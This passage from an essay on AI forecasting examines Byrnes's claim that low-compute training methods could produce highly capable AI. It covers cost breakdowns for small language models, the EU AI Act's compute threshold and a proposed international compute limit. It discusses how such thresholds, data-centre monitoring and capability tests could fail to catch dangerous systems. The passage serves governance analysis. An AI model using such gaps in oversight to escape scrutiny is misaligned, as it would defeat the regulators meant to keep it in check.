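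Better data is another reason why the rates may not carry over. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that data explains a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example. Karpathy's nanochat, a small LLM, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a saving of roughly 600 times. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

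- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 times from tuning the software to the hardware
- 8 times from better training text

The breakdown is rough, and Byrnes says he has never trained an LLM. If the breakdown is about right, better training text saved more compute than better learning algorithms did. An artificial crow could not use that text, though its designers might find better video or simulations to train it on.

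Byrnes estimates that since the transformer, improvements to the learning algorithm itself have raised efficiency by only about 30% a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gap would take 44 years to close. He doesn't think this counts against his forecast, because he expects a new kind of algorithm, and a single discovery could close the gap at once. He adds that training runs needing little compute would let researchers test ideas much faster than they can with LLMs. Such a discovery is possible, but trends measured on LLMs can't be used to predict when it will happen.

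### What regulators would miss

Some laws and proposals use training compute to decide which AI systems need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Byrnes's imagined system would need about 500 times less compute than the Act's threshold, and far less than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a proposed international agreement to prevent superintelligence.

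The evidence on scale makes such a limit look more useful for ordinary LLMs. The agreement's designers assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so after five years a run at the limit could do what takes 243 times as much compute today. If the compute needed halves only every 13 months, as Forethought reports for small runs, the figure is about 25. Forethought therefore sees less need to restrict research into algorithms, a step that would be "controversial and normally a bad idea", according to the agreement's text. But a limit on compute would not stop a new method that never needed large runs.

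Byrnes thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. About 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards had been sold by early 2023, apparently most of them to individuals. He thinks monitoring every large data centre would give governments only slightly more control. He also doubts that governments could regulate the research, because people would do it with small experimental models and publish the results openly.

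Byrnes doubts that large organisations could protect everyone else, even if they still had the strongest AI. He argues that a small group's AI would be dangerous if it could design a pandemic, however much better other AIs were, and that powerful institutions often fail to prevent known dangers. He also thinks AGI that was cheap to run would cause trouble even if training stayed expensive, because someone would eventually leak a trained AGI's parameters and others could adapt it cheaply.

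An artificial crow that needs little compute would not create these dangers by itself. DreamerV3's training used at most one forty-thousandth of the EU's compute threshold, but regulators have little reason to worry about a program that looks for diamonds in Minecraft. Compute thresholds fail only if small systems become highly capable. Regulators could test what systems can do instead of counting FLOP, but Byrnes points out that a machine that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer later.
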